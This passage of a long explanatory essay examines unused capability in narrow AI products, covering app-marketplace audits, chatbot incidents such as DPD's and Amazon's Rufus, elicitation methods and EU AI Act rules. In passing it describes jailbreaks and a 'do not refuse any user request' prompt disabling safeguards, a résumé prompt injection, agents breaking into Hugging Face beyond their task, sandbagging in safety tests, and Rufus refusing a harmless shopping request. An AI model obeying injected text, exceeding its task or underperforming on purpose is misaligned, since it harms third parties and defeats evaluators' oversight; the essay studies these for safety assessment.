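The abstract gives a higher figure of 178 apps, or 89%, for those that can do tasks from more than 15 areas "or be malicious". In the detailed results, 178 is the number of apps that completed at least one malicious task, nearly always after the researchers had used known techniques to get around a model's safeguards. The 89% is therefore a finding about safeguards, and the figure for the overhang is 72%.

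Three volunteers checked 300 of GPT-4o's decisions as a judge and agreed with 283, or about 94%. GPT-4o could read only text, so it sometimes gave an app credit for drawing a picture that the app had only described. Errors at this rate are unlikely to explain the main result. If one pass were enough to credit an app with a category, and the judge wrongly passed 6% of refusals, an app that refused all ten tasks in every category would be credited with about nine of the 20 categories on average, well short of 15.

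It is unclear whether these apps were ever meant to be narrow. The developer of a popular writing helper may not mind if it answers a question about tax. AgentBuilder makes many of its apps' prompts public, and when Zhang and colleagues scored 11,176 of them, 43% contained no limits on what the app should do. Many marketplace apps therefore break no instruction when they give an off-topic answer, unlike the assistants in OffTopicEval, which had all been told what to refuse.

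Some developers probably gave little thought to their prompts. Nineteen had each published more than 1,000 apps in the GPT Store, and the most prolific had published 8,530.

### What kept some apps narrow

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer does write limits. They took a prompt with no restrictions and wrote a second version with the features of a well-designed prompt, including explicit limits. They built an app from each version on all four platforms and repeated the procedure five times. The limits reduced the number of out-of-scope tasks the apps completed by between 5.3% and 80%. The largest reduction was on AgentBuilder, where an app went from completing 15 of 21 kinds of out-of-scope task to completing three. The same wording worked much less well on Poe with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. A few added sentences can therefore prevent most out-of-scope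 behavior in one product and almost none in another, which agrees with the OffTopicEval results on reminders.

The 27 apps that failed the common-knowledge questions rarely did anything outside their own category. Some checked whether a request was on topic before answering, such as a Coze app that responded only to messages about self-driving tours. Others had a fixed sequence of steps, such as a ten-question IQ test that gave users no way to ask for anything else. A third group accepted or produced only pictures, and one Poe app drew an image whatever the user typed.

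The topic checks were the weakest of these restrictions. They depended on the language model's judgment, and some apps that had them still did unrelated work. The fixed steps and formats held up better. They limit what the product can do, whatever the model is capable of. The image app's model may well be able to answer how many seasons there are in a year, but the product has no way to output the answer.

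Apps in the GPT Store come with web search and an image generator switched on by default, so an app for lawyers can also draw a picture or look up tomorrow's weather. On Coze and AgentBuilder, no app outside the image category could produce images, and only three Coze apps and 14 AgentBuilder apps could handle weather questions, which need current information. AgentBuilder did connect apps to Baidu's map service by default. The researchers found 258 apps with this connection and judged that 117 of them had no use for it. One of the 117 was a divorce counseling app whose developer had probably forgotten to remove the connection.

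The table also bears on Lei and colleagues' claim that an assistant that answers a harmless but forbidden question has lost control in general. In the GPT Store, 49 of 50 apps strayed from their task in at least 15 categories, but none completed a malicious task when the researchers asked for it plainly. On Coze, fewer apps strayed, but 13 completed a malicious task. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some developers' prompts were disabling the model's safeguards, and confirmed with their own apps that an instruction such as "do not refuse any user request" could do this. Keeping to a task and refusing dangerous requests therefore seem largely separate in ordinary use. The distinction mattered much less under deliberate attack, when 46 of the 50 GPT Store apps completed at least one malicious task.

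The audit covers popular public apps whose details the researchers collected in 2024, and excludes tools that companies build for their own staff. Zhang and colleagues expect any product built the same way to have the same problem. This is probably true of products that accept and return free text, but the narrow apps in their own sample are good evidence that it isn't true of every product that uses a language model.

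### What OpenAI's usage figures count

Companies that run the models see far more conversations than any auditor can. OpenAI, which uses "capability overhang" to mean people's shallow use of AI tools, used its own records to estimate it. It found a sevenfold difference between a ChatGPT Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile of use and one at the median.

OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working through a problem before it answers. The company calls this quantity "thinking capabilities", a confusing name for an amount of text. A subscriber who asks twice as many hard questions uses about twice as many tokens, but the model's abilities stay the same.

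Heavy users used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message as the typical user. The rest of the difference, a factor of a little over two, presumably comes from sending more messages, although ratios between percentiles don't have to multiply exactly. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber, and more than five times as many per message.

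OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that people in the leading ones used three times as many reasoning tokens as people in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. This may be because the comparison covers only Plus subscribers. Plus costs $20 a month, which OpenAI points out is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be keener than those in richer countries.

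The measure's main weakness is that it compares two amounts of use and includes no estimate of what the tools could do. The ratio would still be seven if every subscriber used twice as many reasoning tokens next year, or if OpenAI released a far better model that everyone used in the same proportions. OpenAI concedes that the comparison is an "imperfect proxy" because it doesn't measure the most the tools can do, but argues that it probably understates the gap, since it leaves out subscribers to more expensive plans.

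It is also doubtful that one can infer higher productivity from greater use of reasoning tokens. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that the figures can't establish an effect on productivity, let alone a causal one, and that OpenAI can't see how much people in each country use its competitors' models. OpenAI does cite a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits these tools would both use them more and save more time with them, so one would expect this correlation even if urging everyone else to use them had no effect.

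OpenAI also found that among people who use ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. These figures measure unused abilities more directly than the token ratio does, but they may include people who don't need the features. For example, heise online notes that some of the 19% may have jobs with no data to analyze.

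OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's program for selling to governments, announced the findings along with an expansion of that program. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), the overhang has become a gap between people who take advantage of AI tools "and everybody else". This gap is between two groups of customers, who could close it by buying more. OpenAI's interest is a reason to be careful with a word like "overhang", which makes ordinary light use sound like a problem, but it doesn't make the token counts wrong.

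None of this measures the unused capability in a single-purpose product. The figures come from ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, and OpenAI says it left out what is available only through its API. A door lock built on that API would therefore not appear in the data. If it did, it would look like an extremely light user, because it uses only a few tokens per visitor. Replacing its model with a much stronger one would enlarge the overhang without changing the number of tokens.

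### Chatbots that customers led astray

An audit can show that products would do work unrelated to their purpose if asked. Case reports describe what happened when customers requested such work, but many of the best-known cases have little to do with a capability overhang.

The chatbot of DPD, a parcel delivery company, could clearly do more than its job required. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a London pianist, couldn't get it to help him find a missing parcel, so he started asking it for other things. According to TIME, the bot swore, told a joke, wrote poetry about how useless it was and called DPD the "worst delivery firm in the world". Its underlying model could write verse even though tracking parcels doesn't require it, and one customer's requests were enough to bring the ability out. TweakTown quotes DPD's confirmation that the chatbot was its own. The company blamed an error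 after a system update the day before, and immediately switched off the AI part of the chat. The screenshots had more than a million views, and DPD suffered some ridicule.

The equally famous case of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, is different. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* recounts how, in late 2023, a visitor to the dealer's website told its sales bot to agree with everything he said, then got it to agree to sell him a $76,000 Tahoe for one dollar. The bot handled the exchange very badly, but discussing car prices was its job, so the visitor used only abilities that the product needed.

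Zhang and colleagues use the term "capability downgrade" for this kind of failure, in which someone's input makes an app fail at its own task. Their example is a résumé that contains an instruction for the model to praise the candidate. When they added similar misleading text to 2,790 test cases, it led six open-weight models to give wrong responses in 24% to 36% of them. This is a serious weakness in a product that judges people or prices, but a system with no spare abilities could have it too.

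In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy. Moffatt sued and won, and the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (University of Sydney, 2026). This is the only one of the three cases in which a customer lost money, and the chatbot stayed on the subject of air fares throughout.

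Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, is a better example of an overhang, and a more worrying one. Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026, users got it to produce material unrelated to shopping. In one researcher's test, it refused to help find a basic item of clothing but listed places to get dangerous chemicals. In another, it suggested ways for minors to buy alcohol illegally. Reddit users also claimed that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude and that Amazon relied on a simple keyword filter to keep it on topic. The story doesn't include Amazon's account, so the details about the model and the filter are unconfirmed. The tests suggest that a product can refuse reasonable requests within its intended job while answering harmful ones outside it.

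In early 2025, the Chinese social network Rednote quickly added a translator for Americans arriving from TikTok. According to Zhang and colleagues, users found they could get it to do other tasks, at Rednote's expense.

### Two restaurant bots and a disputed screenshot

The cases that circulated most widely in 2026 are also the least certain. In April, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that McDonald's customer-service assistant would debug Python code for free. The story drew 1.6 million views, according to one summary. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this, and that McDonald's believed the screenshots and videos were fraudulent. The source was unnamed, but all the posts used the same image as proof, which supports the denial.

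A month earlier, a nearly identical story had spread about Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated the story as genuine, traced it to a LinkedIn post by the head of a software company, and reported that Chipotle had since fixed the problem. But Chipotle's spokeswoman said somebody had "Photoshopped" the post, and that Pepper didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code.

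In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* described two developers. One had found a way to send requests to Pepper from his own software. The other, Rob Dezendorf, had connected Pepper to a programming tool under the name ChipotlAI Max. Gizmodo reports that Chipotle quickly changed its product to stop this.

These accounts can't all be right. Two points favor the developers' account. A bot with no generative AI would be useless inside a programming tool, and a company has little reason to block people from sending code to a bot that can't read it. But Gizmodo's account of what Pepper could do seems to come mostly from the developers, and Dezendorf said the project had started as a joke. Chipotle might also have changed the bot between March and June. Because the case is disputed, it probably shouldn't be used as evidence of how restaurant bots behave.

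Pepper had almost no overhang if Chipotle's statement was accurate, because it was built to be narrow, but a large one if the developers were right. Customers had no way to tell from the outside which account was true, and apparently the trade press didn't either.

People also disagree about how much harm this kind of use does. The security company Lasso, which Fast Company quotes on Rufus, emphasizes a company's processing costs when strangers use its bot as a free assistant. The legal experts who spoke to Gizmodo were less concerned. One of them, Joseph DeMarco, compared it to taking too many free cheese samples at a supermarket, and another, Yafit Lev-Aritz, thought that Chipotle's costs would hardly change. Both views can be right, depending on the scale. A customer who asks for one Python function costs almost nothing, but software that sends a restaurant's bot thousands of requests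 a day can cost much more. Lev-Aritz saw the greater legal risk in Dezendorf's open invitation to other developers to do the same with other large companies' bots.

### Agents that go further than anyone asked

In the DPD and Rufus cases, the product used its spare ability only when somebody asked it to. Such a product can be embarrassing or even dangerous, but its maker at least knows that the trouble will start with a request, and can restrict what customers type or what the product sends back.

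OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, though no user had asked them to attack it. The agents had a bounded task and used their abilities outside its bounds while working on it. In such a case, the harm falls on an organization that isn't involved in the task, and filtering users' requests wouldn't prevent it because the request was legitimate.

The developer of the agents in that break-in was testing them on hacking, so the task itself called for skill at breaking into computers, and the agents had tools and many steps in which to use it. They went beyond the task only in where they applied that skill. They were not narrow products, and the break-in is a poor guide to what a smart lock might do, since a lock that can only move its bolt has no means of reaching another computer. The comparison becomes more relevant when a maker gives a simple product tools and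 lets it work through long tasks by itself. A help desk that can run code and browse the web is closer to those agents than to the lock.

### The deployments that nobody reports

Press reports are a biased sample of what products do, and they make off-task behavior look more common and more colorful than it is. A delivery bot that writes a rude poem about its employer makes the news, but people rarely report or share screenshots of bots declining such requests or finding parcels. Popular stories also attract imitations, apparently including the McDonald's posts.

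Other effects work in the opposite direction. Someone who has found a free programming assistant inside a shopping app has a good reason to keep quiet about it, and so does the company paying for it. Employees may use internal tools for unrelated work every day without anyone outside the company knowing. An agent that exceeds its task may leave traces that nobody looks for.

We can therefore infer very little from the number of incidents about how often they happen. Zhang and colleagues found 807,207 apps in their four marketplaces, while the incidents above involve about half a dozen products. Many other products can stray too, since nearly three quarters of the popular apps in the audit did so when asked. Most customers probably never ask, and those who do usually get a harmless answer about something like anatomy or Python. This is a guess, because no company has published how many off-task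 requests its product receives, how many it answers and what happens next.

Uneventful use mostly goes unreported, but DPD's statement mentioned it briefly. The company said it had run an AI element in its chat "successfully for a number of years" before the day of the poem. It didn't say how many conversations that covered, or whether anyone in those years had asked for a poem.

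## What capability tests can and cannot establish

DPD's customers mostly asked about parcels, so the company could learn very little from years of ordinary service about what else its chatbot's model could do. The same would be true of a lock run by a model. After a million visitors, its log would contain a million requests to enter and probably none to calculate an orbital transfer, so an assessor who read all of it would learn nothing about the model's ability in physics.

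The product's role is no better a guide to the model's abilities, since the model came with many that the role doesn't require. A safety assessor has to test for those through elicitation.

For the lock, the assessor might first make the changes described earlier, such as deleting the system prompt and adding a screen, more tokens and a calculator, and then ask for an orbital transfer. If the answer is still wrong, the assessor can reword the question, add solved examples, take the best of many attempts and finally fine-tune a copy of the model on similar problems. Any of these steps can turn a failure into a success, so a report that the model failed means little unless it lists the steps the assessor tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only "a claim about a testing configuration".

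### One success and many failures

If the model gives the right change of speed for a dozen different pairs of orbits, it can do the calculation, even if it fails on later attempts. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the assessor may have asked in the wrong way.

How much weaker depends on the search. Suppose the model has the ability, and a fraction q of the prompts that the assessor might try would bring it out. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts all miss it is

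(1 − q)^n

If one prompt in 100 elicits an ability, 300 prompts will all fail only about 5% of the time, so 300 failures would be fairly good evidence that the ability isn't there. If one prompt in 10,000 elicits it, all 300 will fail 97% of the time. If the ability appears only after some retraining, no number of prompts will reveal it. For example, Lee and colleagues' formerly bilingual model would have failed any number of questions in Korean, though retraining soon brought the language back. An assessor rarely knows what share of prompts would work, and so can't easily tell these cases apart.

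A success is evidence of capability only if luck is unlikely to produce it. A smart lock that answers yes-or-no questions at random, for example, will be right about half the time.

### Abilities that ordinary use does not show

In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) compared what GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote in response to ordinary prompts with what they could write on request. Shigemura looked for solutions in which a miracle, a coincidence or some other unexplained event makes the problem go away. Each model wrote a story and gave practical advice five times for each of ten situations, such as a quarrel or a shortage of time, for 300 texts in all.

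None of the 300 contained a solution of this kind, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 1.2% for how often such solutions occur. When Shigemura asked the same models directly for examples, they produced them in 75 of 90 attempts.

The narrow interval could easily mislead an assessor. It bounds how often the models write such solutions in response to those ordinary prompts, but doesn't show whether they can. In this case nobody would have doubted that they can, since describing a miracle takes no special skill. Listing miracles is also easier than working one into a story. Shigemura classified all 300 texts alone and counted doubtful cases as ordinary solutions, so a second reader might have found a few exceptions. These models can surely all describe a miracle, so the 15 failed requests mean that even a direct request sometimes understates what a model can do.

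Wording alone can change a model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and several rewordings of each. Another language model wrote the rewordings, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the subject. The researchers switched off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so any change in an answer would come from the wording.

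Rewording the questions typically moved average scores by no more than five points, but individual answers changed much more. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wording and when the researchers counted its most frequent result across all wordings of each question. Yet the two results differed for 23% of the questions, with the model gaining as many right answers as it lost.

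Faghih and colleagues therefore report a floor (questions right in every wording) and a ceiling (questions right in at least one), similar to those described earlier for repeated attempts. In some cases the ceiling was 30 points above the ordinary score. The ceiling matters for misuse because a person who wants a dangerous answer can keep rephrasing the question.

The ceiling is easy to inflate, however. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and guesses independently on five rewordings of a question with four options. The chance that at least one guess is right is

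1 − (3/4)^5 = 1 − 243/1024 ≈ 76%

If a four-option multiple-choice exam gave credit for any right answer in five tries, a model guessing at random would get credit for about three quarters of the questions. Real guesses are rarely independent, since a model that favors option B will tend to pick it every time, so the score from guessing would usually fall between 25% and 76%. Requiring at least four right answers out of five would reduce the chance of getting credit for a question through independent guesses to 1.6%. If the question were whether a lock will open or stay shut, five independent guesses would include a right one 97% of the time.

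This problem mostly doesn't affect Faghih and colleagues' own figures, because their models answered in free text and were unlikely to guess the right name or number. It does matter for anyone who uses the measure on a multiple-choice test.

Even when some rewording of a question would work, a user still has to find it. In one test, seven models reworded short factual questions before answering them. Six then got more answers right, but the gains were small and sometimes came with many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% right to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer much less often.

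An assessor who has the model's file can also look for information that never reaches the output. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with linear probes, the kind of fitted formula that had recovered the count of a's from Jain and colleagues' networks. They labeled 920 requests of the sort people give AI assistants by whether each one needed outside information, whether it needed any calculation or comparison, and whether carrying it out would change something in the world. Probes applied to the values inside Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right for 94.02% of the requests, while the model itself, when asked to label them, got all three right for 68.04%. The gaps for three other models were between 25 and 38 percentage points.

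The labels describe what each request needs, not whether the model could carry it out, so the 26-point gap doesn't measure hidden ability. The comparison was also uneven, because the probes learned from 1,600 labeled requests while the model's prompt contained only four. Simple classifiers that used only the text of each request reached 83% to 86%, which is 8 to 11 points below the probes.

That smaller advantage seems to be real. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that gives the number of cables in a report called "Current Stock" and then asks how many cables the report lists. (The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the answer is already in the request.) Llama's probes got 60% of these fully right, while the text classifiers got at most 39%. The researchers didn't test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool.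 A probe can therefore suggest where to look for an ability, but proving that the model has it still requires getting the model to do the task.

### What people can add without retraining

A test result can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because people find better ways to use it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on such improvements, including tools, better prompts, software that organizes a model's work, methods for choosing among several answers, and small amounts of extra training. Five more points on a mathematics test may not be worth the same as five more on a general-knowledge test, so the paper converts each improvement into an amount of computing.

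They call the result the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C, add the improvement and record the score. Then estimate C′, the amount of training computing that a model without the improvement would need to get the same score. The gain is

C′ / C

For example, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. Its gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing its training compute more than 20-fold.

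These are some of the other estimates:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
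| Training on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | The same |

Most of the gains were above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing for GPT-4's training cost around $50 million, so 0.01% would be about $5,000, an amount many people could afford even though very few organizations could have trained GPT-4.

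These estimates are rough. They involved no new experiments, and many of the gains are lower limits that depend on which models other people had tested. A gain of 20 on one test also doesn't make a model as good in general as one trained with 20 times the computing. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic and little else. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because many current models routinely reason step by step and use tools. An assessment that starts with one of these models already includes some of the gains, so adding them again would count them twice.

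Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, update the argument in *Position*. They discuss "non-model gains", their term for improvements that don't come from a better underlying model.

Using more computing for each answer can improve a model's performance, an effect called inference gain. With a method that repeatedly combines a model's own attempts, a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Simple products often use small models, so a small model's score on single, quick answers may be a poor guide to what a user willing to wait could get from it.

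A system can gain capability from the software around its model. Google's Big Sleep, for instance, gave a language model tools for reading and testing code, and in 2024 the system found a previously unknown security flaw.

The third source is restricted assets, such as classified data or specialized hardware that only a few organizations have. Outsiders will find the gain from these assets very hard to estimate. Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialized data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. But in the summary table of Davidson and colleagues' paper, the gains of that size come from training on human examples and preferences, and from combining cleaned mathematical data with a majority vote among many answers. Neither required secret material, so these gains are weak evidence about what a government could do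 with its own files.

Goemans and colleagues use "elicitation failure" for the growing difficulty developers have in bringing out what their models could do in other people's hands, and "overhang cost" for the expected harm of failing to find a particular ability. An elicitation failure can have almost no overhang cost, as when an assessor misses that the lock's model can do orbital mechanics. Missing a skill at breaking into computers also does little harm while the model can only move a bolt. If someone later connects the same model to the internet, the expected harm from that mistake could be very large, even though the test and the model haven't changed.

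One objection is that the underlying model still limits what these additions can achieve. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that Big Sleep and many other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier. They answer that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the highest level doesn't rise. They also say that most systems built on leading models don't meaningfully extend what those models can do. A list of residents and a bolt are unlikely to give a model any skill it lacked, so one thorough test of the model can give an approximate upper limit on what many simple products that share it can do.

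### Models in physical devices

Goemans and colleagues see physical devices as a likely future source of capability gains, which they call "embodiment gain". Robots used to run on fixed control programs, but recent ones can use a general model to interpret a request and turn it into movement. With such a robot, a model that could only describe how to open a valve can open it. These robots can also take on new tasks without separate training for each.

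Familiar weaknesses also become more serious in a robot. If a user tricks a chatbot, or the chatbot makes something up, the immediate result is bad text, but the same fault in a robot could injure someone. Testing the model alone won't reveal this danger, because it depends on the robot's motors and sensors. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers work with hardware manufacturers to understand how people will use the devices, and adapt their tests accordingly.

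The apartment lock is already a very limited device of this kind. It has one moving part, so an assessor can list the physical mistakes it could make. It could let in the wrong person or keep out the right one. Nobody could write a complete list for a household robot with two arms.

### How much ability remains hidden

The lock would have a large capability overhang even if developers had already brought out everything their models could do. Researchers disagree about how much more would appear with greater effort, that is, how fast T, the set of tasks the model can do, grows with effort.

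*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many abilities of AI models remain undiscovered. Like Clark, it cites GPT-3, most of whose known abilities were discovered only after its release. It argues that companies now rush to the next model before anyone has properly studied the current one. A model that has just reached a danger line in a test may therefore have abilities well past it. The post's author, who had studied open models at the company Conjecture, expects that in three years people will know much more about how to use models, just as they know much more now than they did three years earlier.

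Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disagreed in a comment on the post. His best guess was that the elicitation gap had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. He attributed this to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers now do this on a large scale, and it brings out many abilities that testers once needed clever prompts to elicit.

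Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, so Greenblatt accepted that models might be under-elicited on messier tasks. As a rough upper limit, he suggested assuming that better elicitation could make a model as good at these tasks as at the ones it was trained for. He also thought that spending vast amounts of computing on each answer might bring abilities forward by 6 to 12 months, though at an impractical cost. He found it plausible that a decent amount of effort could make models much more useful to someone developing a biological weapon, which would make models with publicly available weights more dangerous than they seem.

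The examples in the discussion suggest that the gap depends on the task. One commenter noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, with only a basic command-line tool, compared with 74% in a better setup. That is a small difference, in a field where companies have worked hard on elicitation. The gap seems larger for running a shop. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model made many mistakes as a shopkeeper, and the company thought that more careful prompts and better business tools would probably have fixed many of them.

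Greenblatt's argument is convincing for abilities like orbital mechanics, where answers are easy to check, but weaker for abilities that no developer has reason to reward. Another commenter objected that elicitation methods may gradually stop working as models advance, and that a rough limit isn't enough for high confidence in safety. Even a gap that stays the same size would become more worrying as models improve, because the hidden abilities would be more advanced.

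A good test of these claims, suggested in one reply, is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's models if people used the best elicitation now available. If they could, much of the apparent progress was in abilities the older models already had. The discussion's examples date from when GPT-5 was a leading model, but the comparison would be just as useful with newer models.

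### Arguments from inability

A developer may argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm. This argument can form part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer identifies what an attacker would need the model to do, tests the model on those tasks with strong elicitation, and shows that it fails. Goemans also led a 2024 paper that gives a template for applying this argument to cyberattacks.

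The argument depends on the elicitation being strong enough. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that a test can underestimate a model's ability, and that one possible cause is sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. Asking more questions may not help at all if the model is sandbagging.

Fine-tuning is a stronger approach. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, proposes that developers train special versions of each model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon, and test those. If even the special version fails, that is much better evidence that the original model can't do the task. Developers have to keep this training short, though, or the result will no longer be evidence about the original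 model.

Some commenters on the post thought this still wouldn't find the limit. One pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because other people will keep building better software around it. The post's author agreed that this software matters, but replied that companies sometimes have specialized versions in-house and don't seem to test even those.

Fine-tuning can also miss abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do a task best by a method no human would use, in which case training it to imitate human examples would hold it back. The training might also need more examples than anyone has. The essay concludes that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question".

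The difficulty is greatest when people can't check the answers. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested ways to steer models on tasks beyond human supervision, including training on easy problems in the hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. The methods were tried against three realistic difficulties, and none performed reliably well on all of them. Orbital transfers avoid this problem because a short program can check them, but it limits what testers can establish about abilities beyond their own.

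Because a test may miss something, Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by introducing protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Suppose models trained with an amount of computing H would be dangerous, and the developer expects people to find improvements with a gain of 5, on their measure of computing, before the next round of tests. The protections should then begin at H/5, or at H/20 if the expected gain is 20.

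The size of the margin is hard to choose. The gains in Davidson and colleagues' table run from about 5 to several thousand and differ from task to task, so a margin wide enough to cover them all would include many harmless models. A developer who chooses a narrow margin is assuming they can predict what other people will invent. Goemans and colleagues want more research on forecasting these gains, but they say that safety decisions can't yet rely heavily on such forecasts.

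It is easier to show what a simple product can't do than what the model inside it can't do. The maker of a lock that runs on a general model probably can't show that the model is unable to plan a cyberattack, but can show that the lock is unable to carry one out, because the code around the model discards every output except "open" and "stay shut". This argument doesn't depend on how well testers drew out the model's capabilities. It depends on the code being correct and on nobody later adding a screen or a network connection, but an engineer can check both much more easily than the contents of a neural network.

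### What developers' frameworks require

The largest developers have written safety frameworks that rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, chosen in advance, at which the company commits to stronger protections. Goemans and colleagues say the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI focus on assessing and reducing risks before release. A developer tests a model for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons. Depending on the results, it might tighten security around the model's file or train the model to refuse certain requests.

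The frameworks have differed on how hard the developer must try to bring those abilities out. According to the former OpenAI employee's post, only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and its public reports contained limited evidence that it was doing so. One commenter, who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, wrote almost three years later that everyone had agreed at the time to add fine-tuning eventually. The post's comparison dates from around 2025, and companies often revise their frameworks, so it may no longer be accurate for all of them.

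Goemans and colleagues report that developers now increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, because finding the absolute limit of the model's ability has become too expensive and uncertain. The lock example used the same kind of cut-off to separate a visitor from a thief who copies the lock's file. This cut-off makes the test manageable, but the reliability of the result depends on how well the developer guesses who will attack and how much they will spend.

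A test before release also can't include methods that people invent afterwards. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep watching public discussions and competitions for new techniques, and retest released models when something important appears. They describe this follow-up as an emerging norm.

A more basic limitation for the maker of a simple product is that thresholds cover only severe harms. A model far below every threshold could still recommend a medical treatment or write a rude poem about its owner. Goemans and colleagues doubt that it would be useful to ask the makers of ordinary products to run the developers' tests themselves. They suggest that developers provide detailed model cards, which describe a model, the tests it went through and what those tests can't show. A lock maker could learn from such a card whether anyone had tested the model for hacking,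 but would still have to find out how the finished lock responds to unrelated questions, such as one about satellites.

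## What rules require and what a deployer can choose

European law doesn't generally require the maker of a simple product to find out what else its model can do. Under the EU AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, the duties for a product depend on the purpose its maker declares, while those for a general-purpose model depend on what the model can do. A door lock that runs on a language model involves both sets of rules, but they leave most of its capability overhang uncovered.

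### Purpose for products and capability for models

Article 3 of the Act defines a product's intended purpose as the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that puts the product on the market under its own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it in their work. If the provider describes the lock in those documents as controlling entry to apartment buildings, that is its intended purpose in law, whatever else its model has learned.

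A system's intended purpose determines how heavy the duties are. Annex III of the Act covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and biometrics, and lists the uses within each that make a system "high-risk". The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, allow for human oversight and show that it meets the requirements before selling it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the intended purpose as the only thing that can put a system on this list. Having a person approve each decision does not change whether a system is on the list, although it may help the provider show that the system's task is minor enough for an exemption.

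Article 3 also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. Since the DPD poem, any company that offers a public chatbot can foresee that someone will ask it for poetry. But the Article 9 duty to evaluate such misuse applies only to high-risk systems. If a lock isn't on the Annex III list, its provider has no duty under the Act to study even an obvious misuse, though other laws on product safety and liability may apply.

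The rules for models depend on capability. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different kinds of work well, however its developer sells it, so building it into a lock doesn't make it narrow. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", which Article 3 ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An unchanged model can fall below that standard when better ones appear. Article 51 adds a fixed threshold, presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

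The Act also has a category for general-purpose systems, which are based on a general-purpose model and can themselves serve a variety of purposes. A lock that can only move its bolt probably doesn't qualify, but it might if it also had a screen that showed whatever the model writes.

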